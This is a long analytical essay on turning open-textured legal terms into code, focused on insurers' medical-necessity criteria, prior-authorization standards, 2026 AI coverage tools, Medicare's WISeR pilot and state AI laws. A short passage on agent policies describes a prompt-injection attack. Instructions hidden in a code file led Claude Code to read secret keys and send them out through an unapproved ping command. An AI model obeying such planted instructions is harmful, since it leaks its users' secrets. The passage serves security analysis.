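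Delegation is different because the drafters left the matter open on purpose. Lawsky's *Law and Flexible Formalizations* gives "gift" in US tax law as an example of intended ambiguity. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, notes that a regulator may also make a rule vague to serve its own interests. Whatever the motive, a programmer who replaces a delegated term with a cut-off, even a sensible one, makes a decision that the law gave to somebody else.

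### Encoding only what needs little judgment

One reply is to keep such terms out of the code. Merigoux, one of Catala's designers, quotes a 2015 white paper by Michael Genesereth of Stanford, who would limit computational law to cases where open texture "can be externalized or marginalized". Merigoux doubts that this limit restrains anyone much, noting that the same paper imagines a walker in the woods of Maine who photographs an orchid and learns from a legal app that she is not allowed to pick it.

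The restriction, like Surden's similar advice, makes sense for much of income tax. But even there, the code needs facts as input. The Catala program for the sale of a home, for example, takes a list of the periods when the seller used the home as a main residence. If the seller divides each year between two homes, someone has to decide which periods go on the list before the program can run.

Lawsky describes a common way to handle an ambiguous term, which is to leave its interpretation to the taxpayer. The formal version of the tax code does not define "gift". It has a place for an amount, and the taxpayer uses the instructions to work out what to enter, as on paper tax forms. This is a good solution, but it relies on a person to interpret the term, so the renaming argument still holds.

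It can also make the program less useful. The Imperial College group attached the vague conditions of the British Nationality Act to the program's answers. The group also mentioned a more sophisticated alternative, using rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases, but these might not cover every case. Merigoux sees a dilemma, because simplifying the law makes the program much less useful, while adding more and more legal practice can make it impossible to run or maintain. In the MRI policy, the comparison with six weeks needs the least judgment, but a program that did only that could not approve anybody, because approval also requires establishing that the patient had not improved.

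### Relying on decided cases

A boundary can be drawn without a definition, and the philosopher Ben-Yami criticises Waismann for seeming to think otherwise. Courts draw boundaries by deciding cases, and Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop* that an open term can close as decisions accumulate.

The main example is the phrase "economic in nature", which partly determines whether the US Congress can regulate an activity as interstate commerce. In the abstract, the phrase is open to interpretation. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court considered people who grew marijuana for their own medical use, and lower courts must now follow its conclusion on such facts, so the phrase's meaning is settled for those cases.

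Heydari and Leowald also use a theory of precedent by the philosopher John Horty, in which courts' past decisions establish a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle under the park rule, giving more weight to its dangerous speed than to its recreational use. A later court must then treat a motor scooter as a vehicle if the same two reasons apply. It cannot treat a child's tricycle as one, because the only reason that applies is recreational use. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

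This is probably the best reply, because it explains how a term can become settled without anyone defining it. A program could store the ranking and a solver could check it for contradictions, but somebody still has to decide whether the scooter's speed is dangerous to pedestrians. "Dangerous" is also a predicate that the programmer could rename.

Courts can also overturn a settled classification, as a footnote in the paper shows. In 1992 a US appeals court held that a floating construction platform was not a "vessel". An appeals court later followed that precedent in holding that a dredge, a barge used for digging under water, was not a vessel either. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. A program containing the old classification would still have passed every type check and proof after the ruling.

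Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink as precedent accumulates. That could well happen in a stable field, but they don't measure it. New technology also keeps creating situations that no court has considered.

They propose a system based on these ideas, in which a language model translates law into an extension of Catala and a small program called the kernel checks the result. The system has not yet been tested against its rivals. For the commerce question, the kernel would require the model to mark each of five factors as "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and to write a justification. This would prevent the model from skipping a factor. But the justification is a text field, so the single word "because" would pass the type check.

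Heydari and Leowald claim in one passage of their paper that the kernel verifies that the translation is correct, but admit in another that the program might encode the wrong rule. The renaming argument supports the admission, because the kernel checks types, conflicts and stated constraints, none of which depends on what the terms mean. They also propose tests based on worked examples from legal commentary. These would help, since a lawyer has chosen the expected answers and would notice a 60 typed for a 6. But each test starts with facts that someone has already classified, and Heydari and Leowald concede that no formal system can supply the judgment needed to decide whether an activity is economic.

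### Defining the term with more rules

Another reply is to keep adding definitions until no doubtful term remains. Insurers do publish definitions of medical necessity, and the MRI policy could define "improved" in the same spirit:

```
improved(r) = r.pain_before - r.pain_after >= 2
```

The patient reports both scores on a scale from 0 to 10. This is progress, because two clerks with the same scores will now give the same answer. But the scores may not show whether the patient has improved. If her pain has dropped from 7 to 4 because she no longer walks anywhere, the rule counts her as improved and she loses her route to a scan.

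A definition can also be precise and wrong. The Pomona notes give a hypothetical example in which judges study past cases about vehicles and find that the cases all involved things that have four wheels, can carry a person and are normally used on land. If the judges adopt these features as the definition, the rule allows helicopters in the park and bans wheelchairs.

The process also has no natural end. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises Waismann's view that no set of rules can determine how such terms apply in every possible situation, because nobody can foresee them all. Shapiro and Roberts discuss Waismann's treatment of the word "analytic" and conclude that a definition is no more precise than its least precise term. If "medically necessary" means "ordered by a doctor and clinically appropriate", the definition is as uncertain as "clinically appropriate".

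Shapiro and Roberts say that people make scientific and legal definitions precise enough for the purpose at hand. An insurer can stop defining terms when people apply the remaining ones consistently. It can test this by having two nurses fill in the same patients' records separately and counting the differences. The type checker can't help the insurer decide when to stop, because it accepts the policy at every stage.

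### "Sensitive" and "harmful" in agent policies

Companies now use words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" in their rules for AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, argues that a separate monitor should enforce a policy on everything an agent does, so that security does not rely on the agent's model behaving well. It acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, and it treats verifying this as an open research problem.

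If an agent may not send sensitive data outside the company, a monitor such as FORGE can track a "sensitive" label through every copy and summary the agent makes. The tracking doesn't depend on what the label means, so a label called "green" would work just as well. But someone has to label the data first. A file of medical records is easy to label, but a calendar entry that reads "oncology, 3 pm" may have no label. "Harmful" is harder still because it depends on consequences. Deleting an old backup does no harm unless the main copy later turns out to be damaged.

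One attack described in the paper exploited a gap of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent needed a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown internet domains, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The list of commands allowed without approval should have excluded any that could send data out, but it included ping, much as the MRI programmer's list was wrong about a weakening leg.

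## What happens when medical necessity is turned into rules?

Most American health insurance policies cover only medically necessary treatment, and insurers have spent about half a century deciding how precisely to define that term. They used to define it in general words, but they have increasingly replaced those definitions with detailed criteria, some of which programmers are now turning into code. Criteria make decisions faster and easier to predict. They also move much of the medical judgment from the doctor who reviews a patient's case to the committee that writes the criteria, where the patient has less chance of challenging it.

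### The legal standard

Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 or disabled, generally pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Private insurers define medical necessity in their contracts. *Rules of Medical Necessity* (Monahan and Schwarcz, 2022) quotes one definition that requires care to be "consistent with generally accepted practice parameters" in the relevant specialty, and another that requires it to be "safe, effective, and appropriate".

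| Part of the test | Data a program can check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or treatment of an illness | Codes for the diagnosis and the procedure | Whether the diagnosis is right |
| Reasonable and necessary | Dates and doses of earlier treatments | Whether they failed, and whether the patient needs more |
| Generally accepted practice | Whether a named guideline lists the treatment | Which guideline to follow if two disagree |
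| Safe and effective | Allergies and test results | Whether the likely benefit outweighs the risk |
| Appropriate for this patient | Age, weight and other diagnoses | Which of these matter here |

A program could check the middle column for a million requests overnight without settling anything in the right-hand one.

Maher (2023), in *A Response to Rules of Medical Necessity*, explains the difficulty by comparing life and health insurance. Life insurance pays a fixed sum when someone dies, both of which are easy to establish. Health insurance pays to treat an illness, and there may be no single best treatment. Suppose one treatment restores 80% of a joint's function without side effects, and another restores 90% with a mild risk of them. The choice depends on what the patient prefers. No insurer could afford to promise unlimited care, but few customers would buy a policy that fell far short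 of what a good doctor would recommend. "Medically necessary" is a rough compromise between these extremes.

### From a standard to a rulebook

Early American health insurance policies covered whatever a doctor ordered, including long hospital stays after a minor fall. In the 1970s insurers began requiring that care be medically necessary, but at first they used this requirement only to deny fringe treatments. Then studies found that doctors in some regions provided much more care than doctors elsewhere, with no better results. During the 1980s insurers began to question expensive mainstream treatments and to require prior authorization.

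Patients sued, and they often won. Courts interpret ambiguous insurance terms against the insurer, and a phrase like "generally accepted" is easy to call ambiguous. In several prominent cases, courts ruled against insurers that had refused to pay for high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer, a treatment that later proved no better than cheaper ones. Some scholars therefore urged insurers to write specific rules, which judges would find harder to set aside.

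Insurers have turned medical necessity into specific rules. One UnitedHealthcare policy, for example, covers weight-loss surgery for patients whose body mass index (weight relative to height) is at least 40, or above 35 if they also have a condition, such as diabetes, that obesity has caused or made worse. To find out how common such criteria were, Monahan and Schwarcz examined 180 policies that leading insurers had filed with regulators in 45 states.

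| What the policy does | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a full set of separate criteria part of the contract | 61 | 34% |
| Includes or refers to criteria for some kinds of care | 112 | 62% |
| Only authorises the insurer to develop criteria | 2 | 1% |
| None of these | 5 | 3% |

Of the policies in that 62%, about two-fifths had criteria for four kinds of care or fewer, and 12% had them for more than ten. The survey leaves out plans that employers fund themselves, which do not have to file with state regulators. But virtually all plans use detailed criteria when they first process a request, even those whose contracts never mention them.

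An insurer can add hundreds of rules to a contract with one sentence stating that its medical policies are part of the agreement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Blue Cross of Minnesota did it in 2015, and by September 2021 its website listed 350 medical policies, most of them several pages long. The contract refers to the policies in effect at the time of treatment, which lets the company update them as medicine changes without rewriting the contract. So anyone who encodes the policies has to keep every old version.

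Many large insurers write their own criteria for medical necessity, usually through committees of doctors from inside and outside the company. Others use criteria from Medicare or medical societies, or buy them from specialist firms. More than a thousand doctors worked on one commercial set, InterQual, drawing on about 16,000 medical sources. State laws mostly regulate the procedure for setting criteria, for instance by requiring a doctor's involvement and a yearly review, and leave the content largely to the insurer. The public must pay a substantial fee to see the two best-known commercial sets, InterQual and the Milliman Care Guidelines, so patients usually can't read them before choosing a plan.

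In 2019 a federal court found that United Behavioral Health, which manages mental-health coverage, had given finance staff key roles in writing its coverage criteria. According to the court, the criteria focused on stabilising patients in a crisis and neglected their underlying conditions, so they covered significantly less than accepted standards of care would. An appeals court reversed part of the judgment in 2023. The case concerns one company, but it shows that a committee with senior doctors on it can still produce criteria shaped by cost.

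### How incorporation narrows an appeal

Patient B, whose leg is growing weaker after five weeks of physiotherapy, can appeal the refusal of the MRI scan. Since the Affordable Care Act of 2010, nearly all US health plans have had to offer external review, in which an independent medical expert reconsiders certain refusals. The written policy covers the scan when there are warning signs of serious disease or nerve damage. The expert can read the doctor's notes, decide that a weakening leg is such a sign, and order the insurer to pay.

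Suppose the insurer makes the programmer's list of four warning signs part of the contract. B's leg is not on the list, so the expert may have nothing left to decide.

In *Preserving Meaningful External Review Despite Insurers’ Rulification of Medical Necessity*, Schwarcz and Monahan describe two legal obstacles for a patient in this position. External review is available only for refusals that involve medical judgment, and comparing a record with a list arguably involves none, because the judgment was made when the list was written. If B gets a review, most of the governing laws stop the expert from ordering treatment that the contract excludes. In their longer article, they found only one state, Minnesota, that clearly lets reviewers order such treatment when it is medically necessary. They acknowledge that many of these laws are unclearly worded, so a sympathetic reviewer might still find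 a way to order it.

The insurer's own appeal process changes in a similar way. Federal regulations require an insurer that refused a request on medical grounds to consult a suitable medical professional when the patient appeals. Suppose the contract covers weight-loss surgery only for people whose BMI has been at least 40 for a year. Someone with a BMI of 38, diabetes and a family history of heart disease may have a good medical argument, but a clerk only has to confirm that 38 is less than 40. If the contract also covered people between 35 and 40 who have a "substantial co-morbidity" (another serious condition), a doctor would have to judge whether the diabetes was substantial, but the family history would still be irrelevant.

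Courts offer patients limited help. When the criteria are part of the contract, judges generally treat them as binding, whatever their medical merit. In most disputes over employers' plans, judges also defer to the plan's decision unless it was arbitrary. If an external reviewer sides with a patient, the decision binds the insurer only in that case, so the insurer can apply the same criterion to the next patient.

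In the notation used for compliance checks, P is the insurer's criteria, r is the patient's record, and P(r) is the result of applying the criteria to the record. Under a broad standard of medical necessity, P(r) is evidence about whether the patient needs the treatment, and a reviewer can reject it. Once the criteria are part of the contract, P(r) nearly settles the legal question. A fast, accurate policy engine is then useful for removing mistakes in applying the criteria, but there may be no one with the authority to correct the criteria themselves.

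### The case for rules and the case against

Monahan and Schwarcz acknowledge several advantages of rules. Two patients with the same record get the same answer. Doctors can find out in advance what the insurer will cover. Staff without medical training can approve routine requests, which keeps costs down. An insurer with a research department may follow the medical literature better than a busy doctor can. If a rule reflects good evidence, it can also improve care by steering doctors away from treatments that don't work.

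The main medical objection to such rules is that they rest on evidence about groups. A trial may show that most patients with back pain recover within six weeks without a scan, which is a sensible reason for a general rule. But the trial gives little guidance about a patient whose symptoms differ from the participants'. Rules also go out of date, and the insurer that writes them saves money when they are strict.

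Maher agrees that insurers are replacing standards with rules, but he doubts that this explains much of the trouble patients have in court. He expects patients would usually lose even if employers' plans had no detailed criteria, because judges defer so heavily to the plans. He favours a compromise that Monahan and Schwarcz also discuss, in which insurers apply rules to first requests and reviewers apply the broad standard on appeal. Most requests are never appealed, so insurers would keep most of the savings from using rules. They would also have a reason to write better rules, because reasonable ones would usually survive review under the standard.

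This is probably the best arrangement available, but it depends on people appealing. Monahan and Schwarcz cite studies showing that very few patients appeal when an insurer refuses a treatment in advance, and that most change their treatment instead, so the first decision usually stands. An insurer that automates the first stage therefore needs a way to find bad rules without waiting for complaints, such as asking doctors to review a random sample of refusals.

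### The message standards

Insurers publish most of their criteria as documents for people to read. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) is a typed language that can express such criteria in executable form. It comes from HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records, and its main uses so far are measuring the quality of care and giving doctors automatic advice. In lightly simplified CQL, the MRI rule might look like this:

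```
define LongEnough:
    duration in weeks between FirstSession and LastSession >= 6

define Covered:
    WarningSign or (LongEnough and not Improved)
```

CQL has a third truth value, null, for missing information. If the clinic leaves "Improved" blank for patient A, who has no warning sign, Covered is null instead of yes or no. This avoids the British Nationality Act program's error with abandoned babies, but the insurer's software still has to handle the null sensibly.

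Da Vinci, an HL7 project that brings together insurers, hospitals and software firms, has written three linked specifications for prior authorization:

1. Under Coverage Requirements Discovery, the doctor's software asks the insurer's system, at the moment the doctor orders a scan, whether the scan needs approval.
2. Under Documentation Templates and Rules, the insurer's system sends back a form. CQL attached to the form fills in whatever answers it can find in the patient's record, and the doctor or an assistant answers the rest.
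3. Under Prior Authorization Support, the doctor's software submits the request, and the insurer's system returns an approval, a refusal or a notice that the request is waiting for review.

In January 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule that requires many insurers to offer an electronic interface for these exchanges. It applies to private Medicare plans, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and insurers on the federal marketplace. The timetable published with the rule requires the interfaces by January 2027. Since January 2026, most of these insurers have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days, and give a specific reason for any refusal. The rule recommends the Da Vinci specifications but does not require them, and it does not cover drugs. It also does not require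 insurers to write their criteria in CQL, so an insurer can comply by receiving a request electronically and giving it to a nurse with a printed policy.

Suppose patient C's clinic, which recorded eight weeks of physiotherapy that never took place, sends a request through this chain. The insurer's software can validate the message by confirming that it identifies a patient, that the procedure code is on the official list, and that the dates of the first and last sessions are real and in the right order. C's message passes these checks despite the false entry. Automatic form-filling may even make that entry harder to catch, because the software copies it from the record and nobody has to read it again.

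B's problem is the form. If it offers four boxes for warning signs, the doctor can record the weakening leg only in a comment field that the rule does not use. The message is valid, the null value is never used because every box has an answer, and the refusal lists "no warning sign" as its specific reason. Faster messages would still help B a little, because the doctor might learn of the refusal during the appointment and could object the same day.

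### Two systems from 2026

In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) describe a system they built to turn insurance plans into executable rules. Two of them work at Portland State University and one at Optum, a health-services company in the same group as UnitedHealthcare. The system starts from a procedure code, the standard label a doctor puts on a bill. A search model finds the passages in a plan document that determine whether the plan covers the procedure. GPT-4.1 then describes the procedure with yes-or-no attributes such as "is_implant" and writes rules that use them. Under one rule, the plan covers a "virtual care" visit if it is telemedicine, happens in real time, uses sound and video, and takes place at home and outside a medical facility.

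The search model took the most work to build. About 20 certified coding experts marked the passages that decide coverage in 172 plan documents, producing 1.84 million labelled examples. The team tested the whole system on 814 procedure codes in each of seven other plans, a total of 5,698 decisions, and compared its answers with human ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of running 11,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
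| GPT-4.1 reads the whole plan | 0.82 | $38,720 |
| Generated rules | 0.87 | $22 |
| GPT-4.1 reads only the retrieved passages | 0.92 | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini reads only the retrieved passages | 0.94 | $4,840 |

The last three methods also need a search model, which cost another $2,680 to train. The abstract reports a 44% saving and a 4.5% improvement in F1 score, but they appear to come from different comparisons. The saving matches a comparison with GPT-5-mini, which was more accurate than the rules, while the improvement matches a comparison with GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan, which cost far more. The dollar figures for the language models also look high. At the listed price, $3.52 per code would pay for about 1.8 million tokens (fragments of words), many more than a normal insurance plan contains.

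Finding the right passage evidently mattered most, since it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by ten points. Turning the passages into rules lost half of that gain, but the rules take very little computation to run, and a reviewer can see which one applied. In about three-quarters of the errors, the rule that applied was missing an attribute it needed. An MRI rule without "and not improved" would have the same fault.

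The scores also suggest that most of the procedures in the test were covered, because an F1 of 0.93 with an accuracy of 0.87 is hard to get otherwise. If so, a program that always answered "covered" would have done fairly well too, but Pokharel and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Their system can find the part of a plan that governs spinal MRI scans, but it can't distinguish one patient from another because it never receives a patient's record. The team presents it as an aid for human reviewers, who make the decision. It seems useful for that, but their work doesn't test whether a program can decide medical necessity.

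In *From Unstructured Policy to Computable Coverage*, Yunguo Yu (2026) also applies rules to patients' facts. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Yu works for Zyter TruCare, a vendor of software for insurers, and declares no conflict of interest. In Yu's design, a language model extracts rules from an insurer's policy, people check the doubtful ones, and a conventional rule engine makes every decision. If a required fact is missing, the engine is supposed to return "pending review".

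Yu describes "medically necessary" and "reasonable" as indeterminate when a program treats them as logical conditions, and notes that insurers may keep them vague to preserve their discretion. A program should therefore flag such terms to people rather than silently choose a meaning. In a small test, Yu's tool flagged two of three vague phrases planted in a policy.

The main test applied a policy on lumbar fusion, an operation that joins bones in the lower back, to six invented patients. The engine gave the expected answer for all six, including "pending review" for three. But Yu wrote the rules, the patient cases and the expected answers, so the test shows only that the engine follows its rules, as the paper acknowledges.

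Yu's policy language has type checking, but in the printed example the requirement of twelve weeks' treatment is quoted text, "failed conserv. therapy >=12 wks". A type checker would treat this only as text, so it would also accept "12 days". Later stages convert durations into structured values, but this doesn't correct a duration that is already wrong. During development, the language model sometimes turned "6 months" into "6 weeks". With one version of the instructions, it also missed all five exclusions in a policy, so the resulting program could approve surgery for a patient with an active infection.

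The treatment of missing facts may also have a gap. In the printed record of one decision, the exclusion for severe osteoporosis "did not match (facts insufficient)", and the engine continues. It apparently treats a patient who has not been tested for osteoporosis as one who does not have it. This is the closed-world assumption again, and here it favours approval.

Yu's comparison of two insurers is the most useful part of the paper, although both policies are illustrative. One requires at least twelve weeks of treatment before surgery, while the other requires six months and excludes anyone with a BMI above 40. A patient with a BMI of 42 and fourteen weeks of treatment qualifies under the first policy but not the second. If both policies were written in a formal language, a regulator could use a solver to find such cases and ask the insurers for medical evidence that supports the difference.

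### What audits of refusals found

In April 2022 the Inspector General of the US health department published an audit of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many people choose instead of traditional Medicare. These plans must cover at least what Medicare covers. The auditors took a random sample of 250 refused prior-authorization requests and 250 refused payments from 15 of the largest companies in one week of June 2019, and had doctors and billing experts review the files. The auditors estimated that 13% of the refused requests and 18% of the refused payments met Medicare's coverage rules.

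Two causes stood out among the wrongly refused requests. Some companies applied criteria that Medicare does not have, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A gate enforcing those criteria would have passed all of these refusals, because they complied with the company's rules even though the rules were stricter than the law allowed. In other cases, the company asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. A better form might prevent some of those refusals, but someone had to read the file to find the mistake.

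In a later report, from 2023, the same office found that private companies running Medicaid plans had refused about one request in eight during 2019. The report did not estimate how many of those refusals were wrong.

CMS addressed the problem of extra criteria in a rule that took effect for 2024. Medicare Advantage plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and may add their own only where Medicare's are not fully established. Added criteria must be public and based on published evidence. Plans must also base each decision on the patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. CMS explained in February 2024 guidance that a plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions, but not one that decides from data about other patients instead of the patient's own record.

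A Medicare Advantage plan therefore could not refuse B just by running the MRI rule on three fields. Someone would have to consider the doctor's note about the leg. That requirement does not extend to ordinary employer plans, where an incorporated list may still decide the outcome.

### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections in the spine. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, the coverage rules have not changed, and only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing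 payment. The company for Arizona is Zyter, apparently Yu's employer.

Medicare has a real spending problem. In 2024 it spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds, and the average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. But the way CMS pays the companies is hard to defend. According to Mondaq's *New WISeR Model Aims To Leverage AI Technology To Reduce Costs*, CMS multiplies the number of requests that Medicare did not pay for by the average past payment for that treatment in the region, and gives the company a percentage of the result. If a doctor provides the treatment anyway and wins an appeal, the company has to give the money back. CMS has also said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose*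 (2026).

*Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, written by health economists for The Independent, says the pilot could save money but that companies earn more by refusing more. Repayment after an appeal weakens this incentive only for refusals that someone appeals. If few patients and doctors appeal, as Monahan and Schwarcz found for private insurance, a company could keep its share for most of its mistaken refusals.

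The first results show a drop in treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the pilot's other treatments by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. Treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the new requirement is the likely cause. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary.

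Some of it may have disappeared without anyone judging it. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for his injections. He made one trip only to learn that he needed approval, and a second to get the injection. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill in a form about how he felt, but he had not gone.

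Other evidence points to administrative trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of the pilot and received about 1,800 pages. They show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or for plans to correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports an official estimate that 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt. The other 38% could include requests for unnecessary treatment, requests with missing documents and requests that were wrongly refused, but the estimate doesn't separate them.

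Doctors could separate them by rereading a random sample of the refused requests, as the Inspector General's reviewers did. They would also need to follow up with patients like Curry, who may stop seeking treatment before anyone refuses it.

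## What can a check guarantee when a person must decide the open question?

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, software helps review requests, but only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment. An insurer can build a similar restriction into its own program, which then can't refuse a treatment until a clinician has signed a judgment about the patient. Type checkers are good at enforcing this because a program can test whether a signed entry exists without knowing what "medically necessary" means. They can't show that the clinician read the file before signing. The news outlet ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna took an average of 1.2 seconds to sign each refusal.

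### A refusal that needs a signature

The MRI program refused patient B because a weakening leg was not on the programmer's list of warning signs. Suppose the insurer now leaves that question to its clinicians. It adds a type called Finding, for a recorded judgment by an authorised person that a term applies, or does not apply, to a case:

```
record Finding(r, term, answer)
    reason         : text
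    records_opened : list of documents in r's file
    policy_version : whole number
    signed_by      : Clinician

refuse : (r : Request) -> Finding(r, warning_sign, no) -> Refusal(r)
```

Finding is a dependent type, since it mentions a particular request, term and answer. (A full version of "refuse" would also demand evidence that the patient had under six weeks of treatment or had improved.)

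Only one function can create a finding. When a clinician submits an entry, this function checks her electronic signature, looks up her licence in the state register, and copies the list of opened documents from the document viewer's log. If the signature or licence check fails, the function returns nothing. The rest of the program can store findings and pass them on, but code that tries to refuse B without a finding causes a type error.

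The check guarantees that if the program refuses request r, someone with a valid signature and a registered licence has signed a finding that r shows no warning sign. That finding may still be wrong. A doctor who reads the note about B's leg would probably record "yes", and the program would approve the scan. But a doctor could also sign "no" without opening the file, and the finding would still have the correct type.

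Putting r in the type means that nobody can use a finding about one patient to refuse another, a protection that Fuchs's film service lacked. But a programmer could still add a button that signs fifty findings at once, each about the correct patient. If the insurer then required at least one opened document per finding, the button could open each file for an instant.

The guarantee also depends on conditions the checker can't verify. Clinicians must not share their signing keys, and the licence register must be up to date. Every refusal must also go through the program, because a clerk could otherwise write a refusal letter in a word processor without any finding.

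### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120 has much the same aim. Since 1 January 2025, it has applied to health plans and insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity. The law firm Proskauer notes that the law defines artificial intelligence but not the other two terms. The one-line MRI rule may not count as artificial intelligence, but it would be hard to argue that it isn't a software tool.

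The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces in an unofficial copy, says that such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Its main duties differ in how far a program can help:

| Duty | What a program can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only a licensed doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse | Enforce it, by requiring that person's signature | Whether the person is competent in these issues |
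| A refusal must explain the reasons and the criteria, and tell the doctor whom to phone | Enforce that nobody leaves a field empty | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
| The tool must use the patient's own history, and not only group data | Enforce that the tool receives the history | Whether the history affects the answer |
| The professional must review and consider the history and the doctor's recommendation | Record which documents were open, and for how long | Whether the professional considered them |
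| The tool must not "supplant" the provider's decision-making | Record how often people overrule the tool | Whether they decide for themselves |

Requiring the patient's history as an input does not guarantee that the duty to use it is met. A function can take the whole medical record and still return the same answer for every patient. An auditor can test for this by changing the record and seeing whether the answer changes. No comparable test exists for a doctor's attention, because when the same doctor reviews the same file twice, the result mostly reflects what she remembers.

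The clinician's signature predates SB 1120. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, existing law already had licensed clinicians decide requests on medical necessity. The bill added duties about the software and specified that the clinician must review the individual case. Regulators may inspect the tool, and they must examine each plan's compliance during their periodic surveys. For duties that a program can only record, this oversight matters more than the signature.

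### Other states and the federal government

Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article from the trade body RISE. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington joined California and five others. The laws differ in detail. Illinois, for example, regulates how insurers reduce the billing codes on claims, while Utah requires refusals to rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgment. Several will not take effect until 2027 or 2028.

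Most of these laws don't cover plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Most workers with insurance from an employer are in such a plan, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Federal law entitles these workers to a "full and fair" review, but no regulation yet explains what that means when software does the reviewing.

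The federal government has done less than the states. Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional review refusals based on medical necessity, but RISE reports that the agency that runs Medicare declined to add further restrictions on AI in its rule for 2026. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate defeated an attempt to end WISeR in a party-line vote in July, so the pilot continues. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that some House members want to bar AI from refusing care as medically unnecessary, but that was still a proposal in November.

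The state laws could also lose force. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November that none of these is a statute.

### When the answer is "unknown"

If only a clinician can decide whether there is a warning sign, the program needs something to put in that field before she has looked. "No" would repeat the mistake that hurt B. The field can instead be unknown, like a null in Clinical Quality Language. Three-valued evaluation calculates with yes, no and unknown as follows:

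| x | y | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | unknown | unknown | yes |
| no | unknown | no | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The order of x and y makes no difference, and "not unknown" is unknown. An "and" is "no" if either value is "no", and an "or" is "yes" if either value is "yes", whatever the other value turns out to be.

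Here is the MRI rule (a warning sign, or at least six weeks of treatment without improvement) applied to the three familiar patients and two new ones, D and E, for whom a clinician has already signed a finding:

| Patient | Warning sign | Weeks | Improved | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unknown | 8 | no | unknown or (yes and yes) | yes |
| B | unknown | 5 | no | unknown or (no and yes) | unknown |
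| C | unknown | 8 (false entry) | no | unknown or (yes and yes) | yes |
| D | no | 8 | unknown | no or (yes and unknown) | unknown |
| E | no | 3 | unknown | no or (no and unknown) | no |

A gets the scan without waiting for a clinician, because A qualifies through treatment alone. B's answer depends on the missing judgment, so the program sends the case to a person. For D, the program should first check with the clinic whether the treatment helped. E's blank doesn't affect the result, because three weeks is too short however the blank is filled in.

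The truth table shows that replacing "unknown" with yes or no never changes a definite answer. This method therefore guarantees that a definite result for a whole rule won't change when somebody decides the unknowns.

An unknown result does not always mean that the missing answer matters. Suppose the insurer requires four weeks of treatment for diabetics and six for everyone else. A patient has had eight weeks, but the "diabetic" field is blank. Each half of the rule evaluates to unknown, and so does the whole rule, although the patient meets the requirement either way. The program could avoid this by trying both values for the blank field. If it doesn't, a person will review the case unnecessarily, but the program won't have made a wrong decision.

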